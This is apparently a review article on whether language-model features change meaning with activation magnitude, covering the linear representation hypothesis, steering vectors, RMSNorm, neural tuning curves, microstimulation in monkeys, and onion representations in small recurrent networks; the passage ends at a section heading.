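# Magnitude-dependent feature coding and the limits of linear steering in language models

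## Features as directions, and what activation strength is supposed to mean

In magnitude-dependent feature coding, a neural network stores information so that the same internal signal means one thing when it is weak and another when it is strong. Most current work in interpretability, the study of models' internal states, assumes that language models do this rarely or never. It treats a concept as a direction in the space of those states, and the distance along that direction as a measure of how strongly the concept is present. Researchers rely on this assumption both when they read concepts out of a model and when they "steer" it by pushing its internal state along a direction, for example to make its output more cheerful or more truthful.

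### What a transformer holds while it runs

A language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the token that comes next. Most language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. At each layer the network holds one list of numbers per token, the *activation vector*. In Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on, which Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, write as

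$$x_{i+1} = x_i + c_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector that reaches layer $i$ and $c_i$ is that layer's contribution. The running total is the *residual stream*. Each contribution comes from two parts of the layer: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The MLP contains the *neurons*, units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a nonlinear function.

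In most current designs a layer does not read the residual stream as it stands. A *normalisation layer* first rescales the vector to a standard size. The common choice is RMSNorm, which *Variance Control via Weight Rescaling in LLM Pre-training* (2025) gives, for a vector $h$ with $d$ entries, as

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \, \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} h_j^2 + \epsilon}.$$

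Here $\gamma$ is a learned multiplier for each entry and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. Doubling $h$ also doubles $\mathrm{RMS}(h)$, so the factor cancels, as *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) derives. A layer that takes its input through RMSNorm therefore receives the direction of the residual stream but almost no information about its length. Length still matters indirectly, because the layer's output is added back to the unnormalised stream, and an addition of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one.

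### The linear representation hypothesis

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents and uses: that the text is in French, or that the subject of the sentence is plural. The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how networks store features. Its standard statement comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $W_i$, and when several features are present with values $x_1, x_2, \dots$ the activation vector is

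$$h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots = \sum_i x_i W_i.$$

The features may be complicated functions of the text, but the activation vector has to be a linear function of the feature values. The idea goes back to word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors, and in which *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*. Elhage and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument. Neural networks consist mostly of weighted sums, and a neuron can pick out a linearly stored feature with one weighted sum, while a nonlinear code would take several steps to decode. They granted that nonlinear codes are possible but guessed that such codes would generally be inefficient for networks.

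A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. If few features are active at any one time, a network can give each its own almost-perpendicular direction and so store more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, an effect called interference. Superposition would explain why many single neurons respond to several unrelated things, and why researchers look for directions that run across many neurons.

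Researchers have two main tools for finding feature directions. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that learns a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is true. A *sparse autoencoder* is trained without labels. It learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a small subset of them, usually fewer than 500, plus an error term. Researchers also call these learned directions "features", though the network may not use them.

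Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, revised its definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that the old wording had conflated the claim that every feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah kept the second claim and defined it by two properties. *Composition as addition* means that the vector for two features together is the sum of their separate vectors. *Intensity as scaling* means that stretching or shrinking a feature's vector changes how strongly the feature is present but not what it means.

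Olah ranks addition and scaling above one-dimensionality because losing either would do more damage to the field. If some features fill a plane or a curved surface, most methods still work, because scaling any single point on the surface traces a ray with a fixed meaning, which a probe or steering vector can use. If addition or scaling fails, Olah writes, the field is "back to the drawing board" on questions such as how to think about a network's weights. A weight matrix acts on a sum term by term, so under the hypothesis researchers can study what a layer does to each feature separately and trust that the answer holds at every strength. Both steps depend on the two properties. Olah was not confident that the definition would last, and left open whether it should also require that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity.

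How much of a network has to be linear is a separate question. Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) named the two usual answers. The weak hypothesis is that many of a model's features are linear, and the strong hypothesis is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought the evidence for the weak version was good but considered the strong version speculative, because finding more linear features reveals little about what the search has missed. The distinction matters for one proposal for making models safe, which is to list every feature and check whether any is dangerous. A list of directions can be complete only if the strong hypothesis holds. A confirmed case of meaning that changes with magnitude counts against the strong hypothesis but not the weak one.

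### Steering by addition

*Additive steering* changes an activation vector while the model runs:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ is the steering vector and the number $\alpha$ its strength. The usual way to get $v$ is the difference of means. One collects examples that show a concept and examples that do not, records the activation vectors at one layer for both groups, and subtracts one average from the other:

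$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}.$$

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, for instance, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) took 256 pairs of completions, recorded the vectors at the last token of the prompt, and scaled the difference to length one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists variants of this method. The simplest of these uses a single pair of prompts and adds the result at one token position, while the most common averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position.

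If the linear representation hypothesis holds and $v$ is exactly the direction $W_c$ of some concept $c$, steering does something very clean:

$$h + \alpha W_c = (x_c + \alpha)\,W_c + \sum_{i \neq c} x_i W_i.$$

The value of the concept rises by $\alpha$ and every other feature keeps its value. This result assumes that $v$ has the same meaning in every context and that a larger $\alpha$ gives more of the same concept. The second assumption is equivalent to intensity as scaling.

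The first assumption has some theoretical support. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) restates an argument that all directions that raise a concept's probability are parallel, provided the model meets a condition on how it handles the odds for and against the concept. The paper also acknowledges that nobody knows precisely why steering works. Measurements fit the assumption less neatly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the difference vectors of individual example pairs with their average, which is the steering vector. On the datasets where steering worked worst, the individual vectors were on average more than four times as long as the steering vector, because they pointed in different directions and largely cancelled when averaged. For many vectors of equal length, a ratio of four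 means an average cosine of about 0.06 between two vectors, which is close to perpendicular. Such an average still yields a $v$, and the recipe includes no check for whether $v$ describes the individual examples well.

As for the second assumption, the standard practice is to apply one $\alpha$ to every input, which *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) criticises for ignoring the prompt. The formula adds the same amount whether the concept is absent or already at full strength, so steering can easily push $x_c$ past any value that occurs when the model reads ordinary text. The clean result follows only if the hypothesis also holds at those values.

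### Four things called magnitude

Papers on this subject use the "strength" or "magnitude" of an activation for at least four different quantities. The first is the length of the whole vector, $\|h\|$. The second is its projection on a unit vector $\hat v$, $\langle h, \hat v\rangle$. The third is the value of one MLP neuron. The fourth is the value of one sparse-autoencoder feature, which is typically a weighted sum plus an offset, with negative results set to zero. Because of the offset, the feature's value can be zero even when the projection on its direction is clearly positive, and doubling $h$ need not double the feature's value.

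A vector with two entries is enough to show how some of these differ. Suppose $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and steering adds 5 along the first axis to give $(8, 4)$. The projection on that axis rises from 3 to 8, and the length rises from 5 to about 8.9. A later layer receives the vector after RMSNorm, which (leaving out $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$) raises the first entry from 0.85 to 1.26 and lowers the second from 1.13 to 0.63, so steering weakens the second feature in the layer's input even though it left that entry of $h$ unchanged. However large $\alpha$ becomes, the first entry never passes $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ after normalisation. Doubling the original vector to $(6, 8)$ doubles its length and both projections, but the later layer receives the same input as it did for $(3, 4)$.

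Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven language models. Probes that received only the vector's length did little better than chance, while probes on vectors scaled to length one did about as well as probes on the originals. They concluded that the models encode these concepts in direction and not in magnitude. That is a fair conclusion about the length of the whole vector, but it does not extend to the vector's projection onto a feature direction. Scaling the vector to length one preserves this projection as a cosine, so a code that gives different meanings to different projection values could produce the same results.

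The size of $\alpha$ also means little by itself. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) examines layers of Pythia-410M, a small research model, where activation vectors are typically 15 to 25 long, so a push of length 5 is roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the vector. In a larger model with longer vectors, the same push would be slight. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) therefore sets $\alpha$ as a fraction of $\|h\|$. Some interventions do not depend on length at all. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point to well-known work on how models refuse requests, which used one difference-of-means vector in two ways: adding it, where its length matters, and deleting the component of $h$ along it, where only the line matters. Both interventions worked and were taken as evidence for a single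 refusal direction, but only the addition bears on what distance along the line means.

### How meaning could depend on magnitude

The mildest possibility is that magnitude encodes only intensity. A larger projection on the "French" direction then means that the text is more clearly French, or that the model's confidence that it is French is higher. Both of Olah's properties hold in this case.

Scaling is harder to interpret as intensity when a feature carries a quantity. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish features that mark the presence of something from features that carry a value. They trained a small network to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, and a linear probe recovered the map coordinates of cities held out from its training almost perfectly. With only the coordinate directions left intact, the network's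 accuracy fell from 98 per cent to 93 per cent. With those directions removed, it fell to 22 per cent. The network therefore stores coordinates linearly and uses them. Yet doubling a city's coordinates gives a different place, not more of the same city. Scaling can still count as intensity if we define the feature as "how far west", since a place can be more or less far west, and Elhage and colleagues had already noted that whether a code is linear depends on what one counts as the features. But this approach has limits when a direction carries the cosine of an angle, an example Prieto and colleagues give, because scaling produces a different cosine or, above 1, a number that cannot be a cosine.

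In a *range code*, different intervals of one magnitude stand for different things. For example, values between 1 and 2 along a direction might mark a date, and values between 3 and 4 a price. Doubling a date value of 1.6 gives 3.2, which marks a price, so scaling doesn't just change the feature's intensity. Addition fails too, because two date values can add up to a price value. The code could still be called linear if the feature were defined as the position on the axis, but this is only convincing if later layers use that position as one quantity rather than responding to the two intervals separately.

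An *onion representation* stores several items along the same directions at different scales. Researchers have found one in a small recurrent network. Suppose the letters A and B have directions $a$ and $b$, the first letter of a sequence has scale 10 and the second has scale 1. Then AB becomes $10a + b$ and BA becomes $a + 10b$. To read the sequence, one finds the largest component, subtracts it at its known scale, and then reads what remains. Composition as addition still holds for storage, since the vector is a sum. Intensity as scaling fails, because shrinking $10a$ to $a$ moves A from first place to second instead of making it fainter. In AB, this would put both letters in second place.

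A *curved representation* places the values of one variable along a bent path, such as the circle on which language models arrange the days of the week. Curvature alone breaks neither property. Olah's definition permits it as long as changes in meaning are changes in angle and distance from zero expresses only intensity. A circle centred on zero can meet that condition, but a path breaks intensity as scaling if it crosses the same ray from zero at two distances with different meanings. Additive steering has problems even on a circle that meets the condition. The step from one value to the next points in a new direction each time, so no fixed $v$ can mean "one further", and a large $\alpha$ moves the vector off the circle in a straight line.

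### Storage, reading and effect

Three easily confused questions about a feature can have different answers: how the activation vector stores it, how later layers read it, and what happens to the output when someone changes it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate the first two by dividing the linear representation hypothesis into linear storage and linear access. If only $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, classical results let a network store them all linearly in a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$, provided that they may be read with a nonlinear method. Linear storage therefore does not guarantee that a weighted sum is enough to read a feature.

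*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a probe can separate classes even when there is no consistent direction along which to move an example from one class to another. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* lists three notions of linearity in the literature (parallel differences between word pairs, probes, and steering vectors) that have no obvious reason to agree. It then offers a proof that they do agree for a model's final representations, given a suitable way of measuring angles. Yao and colleagues regard this way of measuring angles as the crux. Steering vectors and probes are both lists of numbers, but they are different kinds of object. If one multiplied a single coordinate of every activation vector by ten, a steering vector would have to grow tenfold in that coordinate to have the same effect, while a probe's weight there would have to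 shrink tenfold to give the same reading.

An odd response to steering is therefore weak evidence about how a feature is stored. If raising $\alpha$ does nothing for a while, then changes the output abruptly, then produces nonsense, the cause could be a range code. It could also be a perfectly linear feature that later neurons read through a threshold, with RMSNorm shrinking everything else in the vector once $\alpha$ is large. The steering vector may also be the wrong one. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a hypothetical layer that adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's. Toxicity then has two directions, one for the current token and one for the previous token. A probe may work well using only the previous token's direction, while the next word depends mostly on the current token's. Steering along the probe's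 direction then works poorly, even though toxicity is encoded linearly in both cases.

Later layers can also partly cancel what earlier layers write. In five of seven families of open models, Patrawala and colleagues found that a layer tends to write a vector partly opposed to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they scaled one layer's contribution anywhere from zero to double, the next layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion, and beyond double it began to weaken. They suggest that this may be why steering sometimes needs strengths of up to ten times a feature's largest natural value, though they did not test this on single features. If they are right, steering with a linearly stored concept would appear to do nothing at moderate $\alpha$, then take effect suddenly once the opposition weakened enough. This would be hard to distinguish from a change of meaning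 by looking only at the output.

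## How neurons in the brain encode quantities

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses called spikes, and its *firing rate* is the number of spikes per second. To learn what the rate depends on, an experimenter varies one property of a stimulus, such as the tilt of a line or the number of dots on a screen, and records the neuron's average firing rate at each value. A plot of these averages against the property's value is the neuron's *tuning curve*.

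### Peaked and monotonic tuning

Many tuning curves are bell-shaped. The firing rate is highest at one value, called the neuron's preferred value, and falls off on both sides. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, point out that such a neuron's response is ambiguous. A neuron that prefers vertical lines responds equally to a line tilted ten degrees left and a line tilted ten degrees right, and only a neuron with a different preferred tilt can distinguish them. A *monotonic* tuning curve only rises or only falls, so apart from noise each rate corresponds to a single value.

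Monkeys have both kinds of neuron for the same quantity, the number of items in view. For *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, Nieder and Miller (2003) trained monkeys to look at one to five dots, remember the number for a second, and release a lever when a later display contained the same number. Of 352 cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, 131 were tuned to number while the dots were on the screen and 111 during the delay. Each tuned cell fired most for one number and less for numbers further away. When plotted on an ordinary number scale, the cells' response curves were lopsided and grew wider as the preferred number rose. On a logarithmic scale, they were nearly symmetric and about equally wide, and a Gaussian (the standard bell curve) fit the responses during the display better, with the average $r^2$ rising from 0.72 to 0.89.

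The monotonic cells were found in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), further back in the brain. Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007), in *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, showed monkeys 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 dots. The monkeys only had to move their eyes to a target, but the number of dots predicted how much juice they would get. Of 57 neurons, 14 fired more as the number of dots rose and 17 fired less. In both groups, the average sustained firing rate changed by a little over 20 spikes per second between 2 and 32 dots.

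Even when a neuron's firing rate always rises with quantity, doubling the rate does not mean the quantity has doubled. Chen and Verguts (2013), in *Spontaneous summation or numerosity-selective coding?*, use a curve fitted to the LIP data in which such a neuron fires at $40.2 + 9.01 \log n$ spikes per second for $n$ dots. With natural logarithms, that gives about 46 for two dots and 71 for 32. Doubling the two-dot rate gives 93, which corresponds to nearly 350 dots on the curve. Halving it gives 23, which is below the curve's value of 40.2 for a single dot. A higher rate does mean more dots, but setting the number by changing the rate would require knowing the whole curve.

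The two kinds of cell may be successive stages of one computation. In several models of number processing, monotonic units feed peaked ones. For example, suppose one unit's response starts to rise at 3, and another's starts at 4 and rises twice as steeply. Subtracting the second from the first and setting negative results to zero gives a unit that responds to 4 and to no other whole number. Roitman and colleagues suggest that LIP cells could supply the peaked cells in this way, though recordings from LIP alone cannot confirm it. If they are right, the earlier cells store number as a single increasing quantity and each later cell responds to one interval of it, so an experimenter who looked only at the later cells might take the whole system for a range code.

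Chen and Verguts questioned whether all the peaked cells recorded in monkeys with no training on number were real. They simulated 100 noisy neurons, half with firing that rose with number and half with firing that fell, and took each neuron's preferred number to be whichever of 1 to 5 drove it hardest. Noise placed some of the peaks at 2, 3 and 4, and the averaged curves were bell-shaped even though the simulation contained no peaked cells. The objection is weaker against *A Labeled-Line Code for Small and Large Numerosities* (Nieder and Merten, 2007), which reports recordings from trained monkeys tested with up to 30 dots. While the dots were on the screen, 150 of 519 cells in prefrontal cortex were number-selective. Their preferred numbers covered the whole range, with 1 the most common and higher numbers progressively rarer. If these were misclassified rising cells, their preferred numbers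 should have clustered near 30, but there was only a slight excess there.

Evidence from people also gives some support for peaked channels. *Visual adaptation reveals multichannel coding for numerosity* (2023) reports that volunteers who had adapted to displays of 50 dots underestimated smaller numbers and overestimated larger ones. Peaked channels would produce errors in both directions, whereas a pair of opposed rising and falling channels would shift estimates in only one.

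None of this proves that an animal uses these cells to judge number. The review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains* describes an experiment that inactivated LIP or the neighbouring ventral intraparietal area (VIP) in monkeys. The monkeys got worse at telling numbers apart, but also at telling colours apart, so the areas may serve attention or decision-making in general. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* (2026) reported that activity in VIP predicted how many hand movements a monkey was about to make, including when the monkey made too many or too few. This links the cells more closely to behaviour, but it is still a correlation.

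### Reading a direction from many cells

Since one bell-shaped cell is ambiguous, the value has to come from several cells together, an arrangement called a *population code*. The best-known example concerns arm movement. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, and cell activity, had monkeys move a handle from a central point to one of eight lights arranged in a circle. Of 323 cells in the motor cortex that were active in the task, 241 varied in an orderly way with the direction of movement, and about three quarters of those followed a cosine:

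$$D(\theta) = b + k\cos(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Here $D$ is the firing rate, $\theta$ the direction of the movement, $\theta_0$ the cell's preferred direction, $b$ its average rate over all directions, and $k$ the size of its modulation. These curves are very broad, and a single cell indicates the arm's direction only roughly.

The group's later solution was the *population vector*. Each cell contributes an arrow that points along its preferred direction if its rate is above $b$, and the opposite way if its rate is below $b$. The sum of the arrows points close to the actual direction of movement.

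Expanding the cosine shows why such a simple method works:

$$D(\theta) = b + (k\cos\theta_0)\cos\theta + (k\sin\theta_0)\sin\theta.$$

For a movement of length one, $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ are its horizontal and vertical components. Apart from the constant $b$, each cell's rate is therefore a weighted sum of the two components. Write $m$ for the movement and $c_i$ for the preferred direction of cell $i$, both as vectors of length one. If $N$ cells have evenly spread preferred directions and the same $k$, the population vector is

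$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{N} k\,(c_i \cdot m)\,c_i = \frac{kN}{2}\,m.$$

With eight cells and $k = 10$, $P$ is $40m$. Both storage and reading are linear here. If the preferred directions clustered along one axis, the same sum would stretch $P$ along that axis, and the decoder would have to correct for that distortion.

The code is linear in the two components of the movement but not in its angle. Averaging the activity patterns for a movement to the right and a movement upwards gives the pattern for $m = (0.5, 0.5)$, which points to 45 degrees but has a length of only 0.71. Averaging the patterns for right and left returns every cell to its baseline, so the population vector has zero length. The review *Arm trajectory and representation of movement processing in motor cortical activity* reports that the vector's length reflects the speed of the movement. In motor cortex, then, the angle of the population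 vector indicates the direction of the arm's movement and its length indicates the speed, which comes very close to meeting Olah's definition of linearity.

### From tuning curves to geometry

The rates of $n$ neurons form a list of $n$ numbers, like an activation vector, so each activity pattern is a point in an $n$-dimensional space. As the stimulus changes, the point traces a path, and Kriegeskorte and Wei show how the tuning curves determine its shape. Two neurons with sinusoidal tuning a quarter of a cycle apart trace a perfect circle. Many neurons with broad, bell-shaped tuning curves for a circular variable trace a near-circle, with most of the variation in two dimensions. If the curves are narrow, each stimulus drives its own small group of neurons, and the path keeps bending into new dimensions. The distance between two patterns then soon levels off as their stimuli become more different.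 For neurons tuned to orientation, two lines that differ by 30 degrees may produce patterns as far apart as two lines that differ by 90.

A small example shows what this means for arithmetic on activity patterns. Suppose seven neurons prefer the values 1 to 7, and neuron $i$ responds to a value $x$ with

$$r_i(x) = e^{-(x-i)^2/2},$$

a Gaussian of width 1 and height 1. One might expect the average of the patterns for 2 and 6 to be the pattern for 4.

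| Neuron's preferred value | Response to 2 | Response to 6 | Average of the two | Response to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

In the average of the patterns for 2 and 6, the neuron that prefers 4 responds at about 0.14, compared with 1 for a real 4. No other value produces the average pattern either, because the neurons that prefer 2 and 6 both respond at 0.5 in it. Each neuron responds that strongly only to stimuli within about 1.2 of its preferred value, and no stimulus is that close to both 2 and 6. The straight line between two valid patterns therefore passes through patterns that no stimulus can produce.

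A later cell's response to the average pattern would depend on how it combines its inputs. A decoder that averages the neurons' preferred values, weighted by their responses, gets exactly 4. One that picks the most active neuron gets a tie between 2 and 6, and a cell that takes its input mainly from the neuron for 4 receives almost nothing.

Adding a fixed step to represent "one more" also fails. If the step is the pattern for 3 minus the pattern for 2, adding it to the pattern for 5 shifts that pattern towards 4 instead of 6. The response of the neuron for 4 rises from 0.61 to 1.08, while that of the neuron for 6 rises only from 0.61 to 0.62. The step also gives the neurons for 1 and 2 negative responses, which real neurons cannot have.

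Doubling all seven responses, however, leaves the peak where it was. One neuron's rate is ambiguous, but the direction of the seven-number vector determines the value, and the vector's length can encode something else, such as contrast or certainty. Bell-shaped tuning is therefore not in itself a range code.

Different sets of tuning curves can produce the same geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei note that rotating all the activity patterns together gives every neuron a new tuning curve but leaves the distances between the patterns unchanged. As a quantity changes, the activity patterns trace a path, and a neuron's tuning curve is the projection of that path onto the neuron's axis. Projecting the path onto any other direction also gives a tuning curve, so a researcher who projects a language model's activation vectors onto a probe's direction and plots the result against some quantity is plotting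 a tuning curve. A bell-shaped plot suggests that the path is curved, as with the features in one language model that resemble place cells, the brain cells that fire when an animal is at a particular location.

### Electrical stimulation as a kind of steering

The closest counterpart to additive steering in neuroscience is microstimulation, in which an experimenter passes a weak current through a fine electrode to make nearby neurons fire. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990), in *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction*, applied it to the middle temporal area (MT) of monkeys, a visual area where more than 90 per cent of neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion. Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to prefer the same direction, so a small current can activate a group whose preferred direction is known.

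*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes the procedure. A monkey watched a cloud of dots, some percentage of which moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest jumped at random. It then reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. On a random half of the trials, the electrode delivered 10-microampere pulses 200 times a second while the dots were visible. Earlier work suggested that such a current directly activates neurons within about 85 micrometres of the electrode's tip.

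The group tested 62 sites in three monkeys. Stimulation had a statistically significant effect at 30 of them, and at 29 of the 30 it biased the monkey's choices towards the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred. The group could also express the strength of the stimulation as an equivalent change in the input. At one site the current had the same effect on the monkey's choices as adding 7.7 per cent correlated dots to the display, and at another the same effect as adding 20.1 per cent. Steering experiments on language models would benefit from a similar unit. Two further checks linked the effect to what the neurons represent. Stimulating two sites only 250 micrometres apart, with opposite preferred directions, pushed the choices in opposite directions, and the effect shrank or vanished when the dots appeared in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover.

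*Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reports that raising the current to 80 microamperes removed the directional bias and made the monkeys worse at the task overall. Language models can also produce nonsense when the steering strength is too high, but probably for a different reason. Cicmil and Krug think that the stronger current introduced noise and may have spread beyond the chosen site, activating neurons with other preferred directions. If it did spread, the direction of its overall effect changed as the current increased, whereas a steering vector keeps the same direction at every strength. The 80-microampere result is therefore poor evidence that very strong firing in the original cells means something different from moderate firing. Testing that would require driving the same cells harder without activating their neighbours.

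Stimulating neurons can also fail to change behaviour when their tuning suggests that it should. Many MT neurons are tuned to visual depth as well as motion. Cicmil and Krug describe an experiment in which stimulating such neurons biased monkeys' judgements of large depth differences but not of fine ones, even though some of the cells were sensitive enough to account for the fine judgements. This is probably because those cells encode depth relative to the point where the eyes are looking, while the fine task required the depth of one patch relative to its surroundings. A probe trained on these neurons could have done well at the fine task, even though steering along its direction would not have changed the monkeys' answers.

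The current may also produce an unnatural pattern of activity. Monkeys need thousands of training trials before they can reliably detect weak stimulation of the higher visual areas when no matching picture accompanies it. Cicmil and Krug take such results as a sign that the evoked activity may be quite unlike what normal vision produces. This resembles the seven-neuron problem, though nobody has shown that the evoked patterns lie off the natural path in that precise sense.

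### How far the comparison with artificial networks goes

The geometric results depend only on how a list of numbers changes with a stimulus, so they also apply to language models. If a model's features have narrow bell-shaped curves, the average of its patterns for two quantities will differ from its pattern for the average quantity, as in the brain. Rotating a set of patterns does not change the distances between them, so researchers can compare the geometry of a brain area with that of an artificial network even when no neuron in one corresponds to a neuron in the other.

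Neurons are noisy in a way that language models are not. The same stimulus yields a different number of spikes each time, and a tuning curve records only the average. For one MT neuron that Newsome and colleagues recorded, the spike counts for the two directions of motion hardly overlapped when 12.8 per cent of the dots moved together, and were indistinguishable at 0.8 per cent. How easily two patterns in the brain can be told apart therefore depends on the distance between them relative to the noise. Kriegeskorte and Wei illustrate this by folding a straight path back on itself without changing its length. Neighbouring values stay as easy to tell apart as before, but values on opposite sides of the fold come close enough for noise to confuse them. A language model that reads the same text twice computes the same activation vector, apart from rounding. The scatter in a plot of one of its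 features comes from other differences between the texts, and a later layer may be able to take those into account. A code that packs several meanings into narrow intervals of one magnitude would therefore be fragile in a single neuron, but is less obviously fragile in a language model.

A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero or rise without bound, whereas the entries of a transformer's residual stream can be negative and have no comparable ceiling. The "one more" vector gave two neurons impossible negative rates, but negative values would be possible in a transformer. Steering can also push a network's activations much further from their usual values than a current can push a neuron's rate.

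The brain also has no residual stream; one area influences another through its own connections. In a transformer, normalisation would affect the codes in this section differently. The seven-neuron pattern would keep its peak. A mixture of rising and falling cells would also keep its information, because the ratio between their rates changes with number. On the curves that Chen and Verguts use, the rising cells fire at about 0.9 times the rate of the falling cells at 2 dots and about twice their rate at 32. If every cell's rate rose in the same proportion, only the length of the vector would encode the number, and RMSNorm would remove that information.

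## A recurrent network that stores a sequence by scale

A *recurrent network* reads a sequence one token at a time and stores all its information about the sequence in one vector, the hidden state, which it updates at each step. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat short sequences. They found that the smallest ones keep the tokens in order by giving each a different scale in the hidden state, and they named this an *onion representation*.

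### The task and the gates

The network reads one to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols with repeats allowed, followed by a marker that ends the input. It must then output the same tokens in the same order. Decoding is *autoregressive*, meaning that the network receives its own previous output as input at each step. At the marker, its only record of the sequence is its hidden state, and the puzzle is how this one vector stores up to nine tokens and their order. The group trained networks with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 entries, five of each size. On 5,000 new sequences, the smallest networks reproduced 95 per cent exactly, those with 64 entries 97 per cent, and the larger ones nearly all.

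All were *gated recurrent units* (GRUs). When a GRU reads the token vector $x_t$, it updates its hidden state $h$ by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t, \qquad z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z).$$

Here $u_t$ is a proposed new state with entries between −1 and 1, which the network computes from the token and the old state. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The *gate* $z_t$ has one value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. A value of 1 replaces the old entry with the proposed one, and a value of 0 keeps the old entry.

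A gate that closes over time can write later tokens at smaller scales. If the gate for some entry takes the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 for three successive tokens, the first token's contribution starts at 0.9 and shrinks a little with each later update, to $0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.99 \approx 0.80$. The second ends at about 0.10 and the third at 0.01. The gate has to close quickly for this to work. If it stayed at 0.5 throughout, the three contributions would be 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and the most recent token's would be the largest.

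### Looking for a subspace per position

Guided by the linear representation hypothesis, the group first proposed that each position in the sequence has its own set of directions in the hidden state, whatever token it holds.

To test it, they froze the trained GRU and learned a rotation of its hidden state, along with a rule assigning each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then ran the network on two sequences and swapped parts of the resulting states. For example, the two sequences might be *k d m c* and *b f a g*. If the rotation has isolated the positions, copying the dimensions for positions 1 and 3 from the second state into the first should make the GRU output *b d a c*. The test succeeds only if the whole output is right.

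The swap always worked in networks with 1,024 entries, and it worked 91 per cent of the time in networks with 512. In these networks, each position has its own subspace. With 256 entries the swap worked only 18 per cent of the time, and with fewer it almost never worked, though all these networks could do the task.

The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. During output, it could then find the pair that begins with the token it has just produced and output the other member. This method fails when a token occurs twice, as happens in about three quarters of nine-token sequences, so the network would also need another mechanism. The group repeated the search with one subspace per pair, this time changing a single token in each test. The swap now worked 97 per cent of the time at size 256 and 54 per cent at size 128, but only 1 per cent at sizes 48 and 64.

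| Entries in the hidden state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy on the task | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap with a subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Swap with a subspace per token pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion edit | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

To check whether the search could find subspaces in such small states, the group trained more GRUs that received only blank tokens during the output phase instead of their own previous outputs. At size 64 these networks solved the task, and the swap with token pairs worked 95 per cent of the time, so the method can find a linear code in 64 entries when there is one.

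### Storing tokens at shrinking scales

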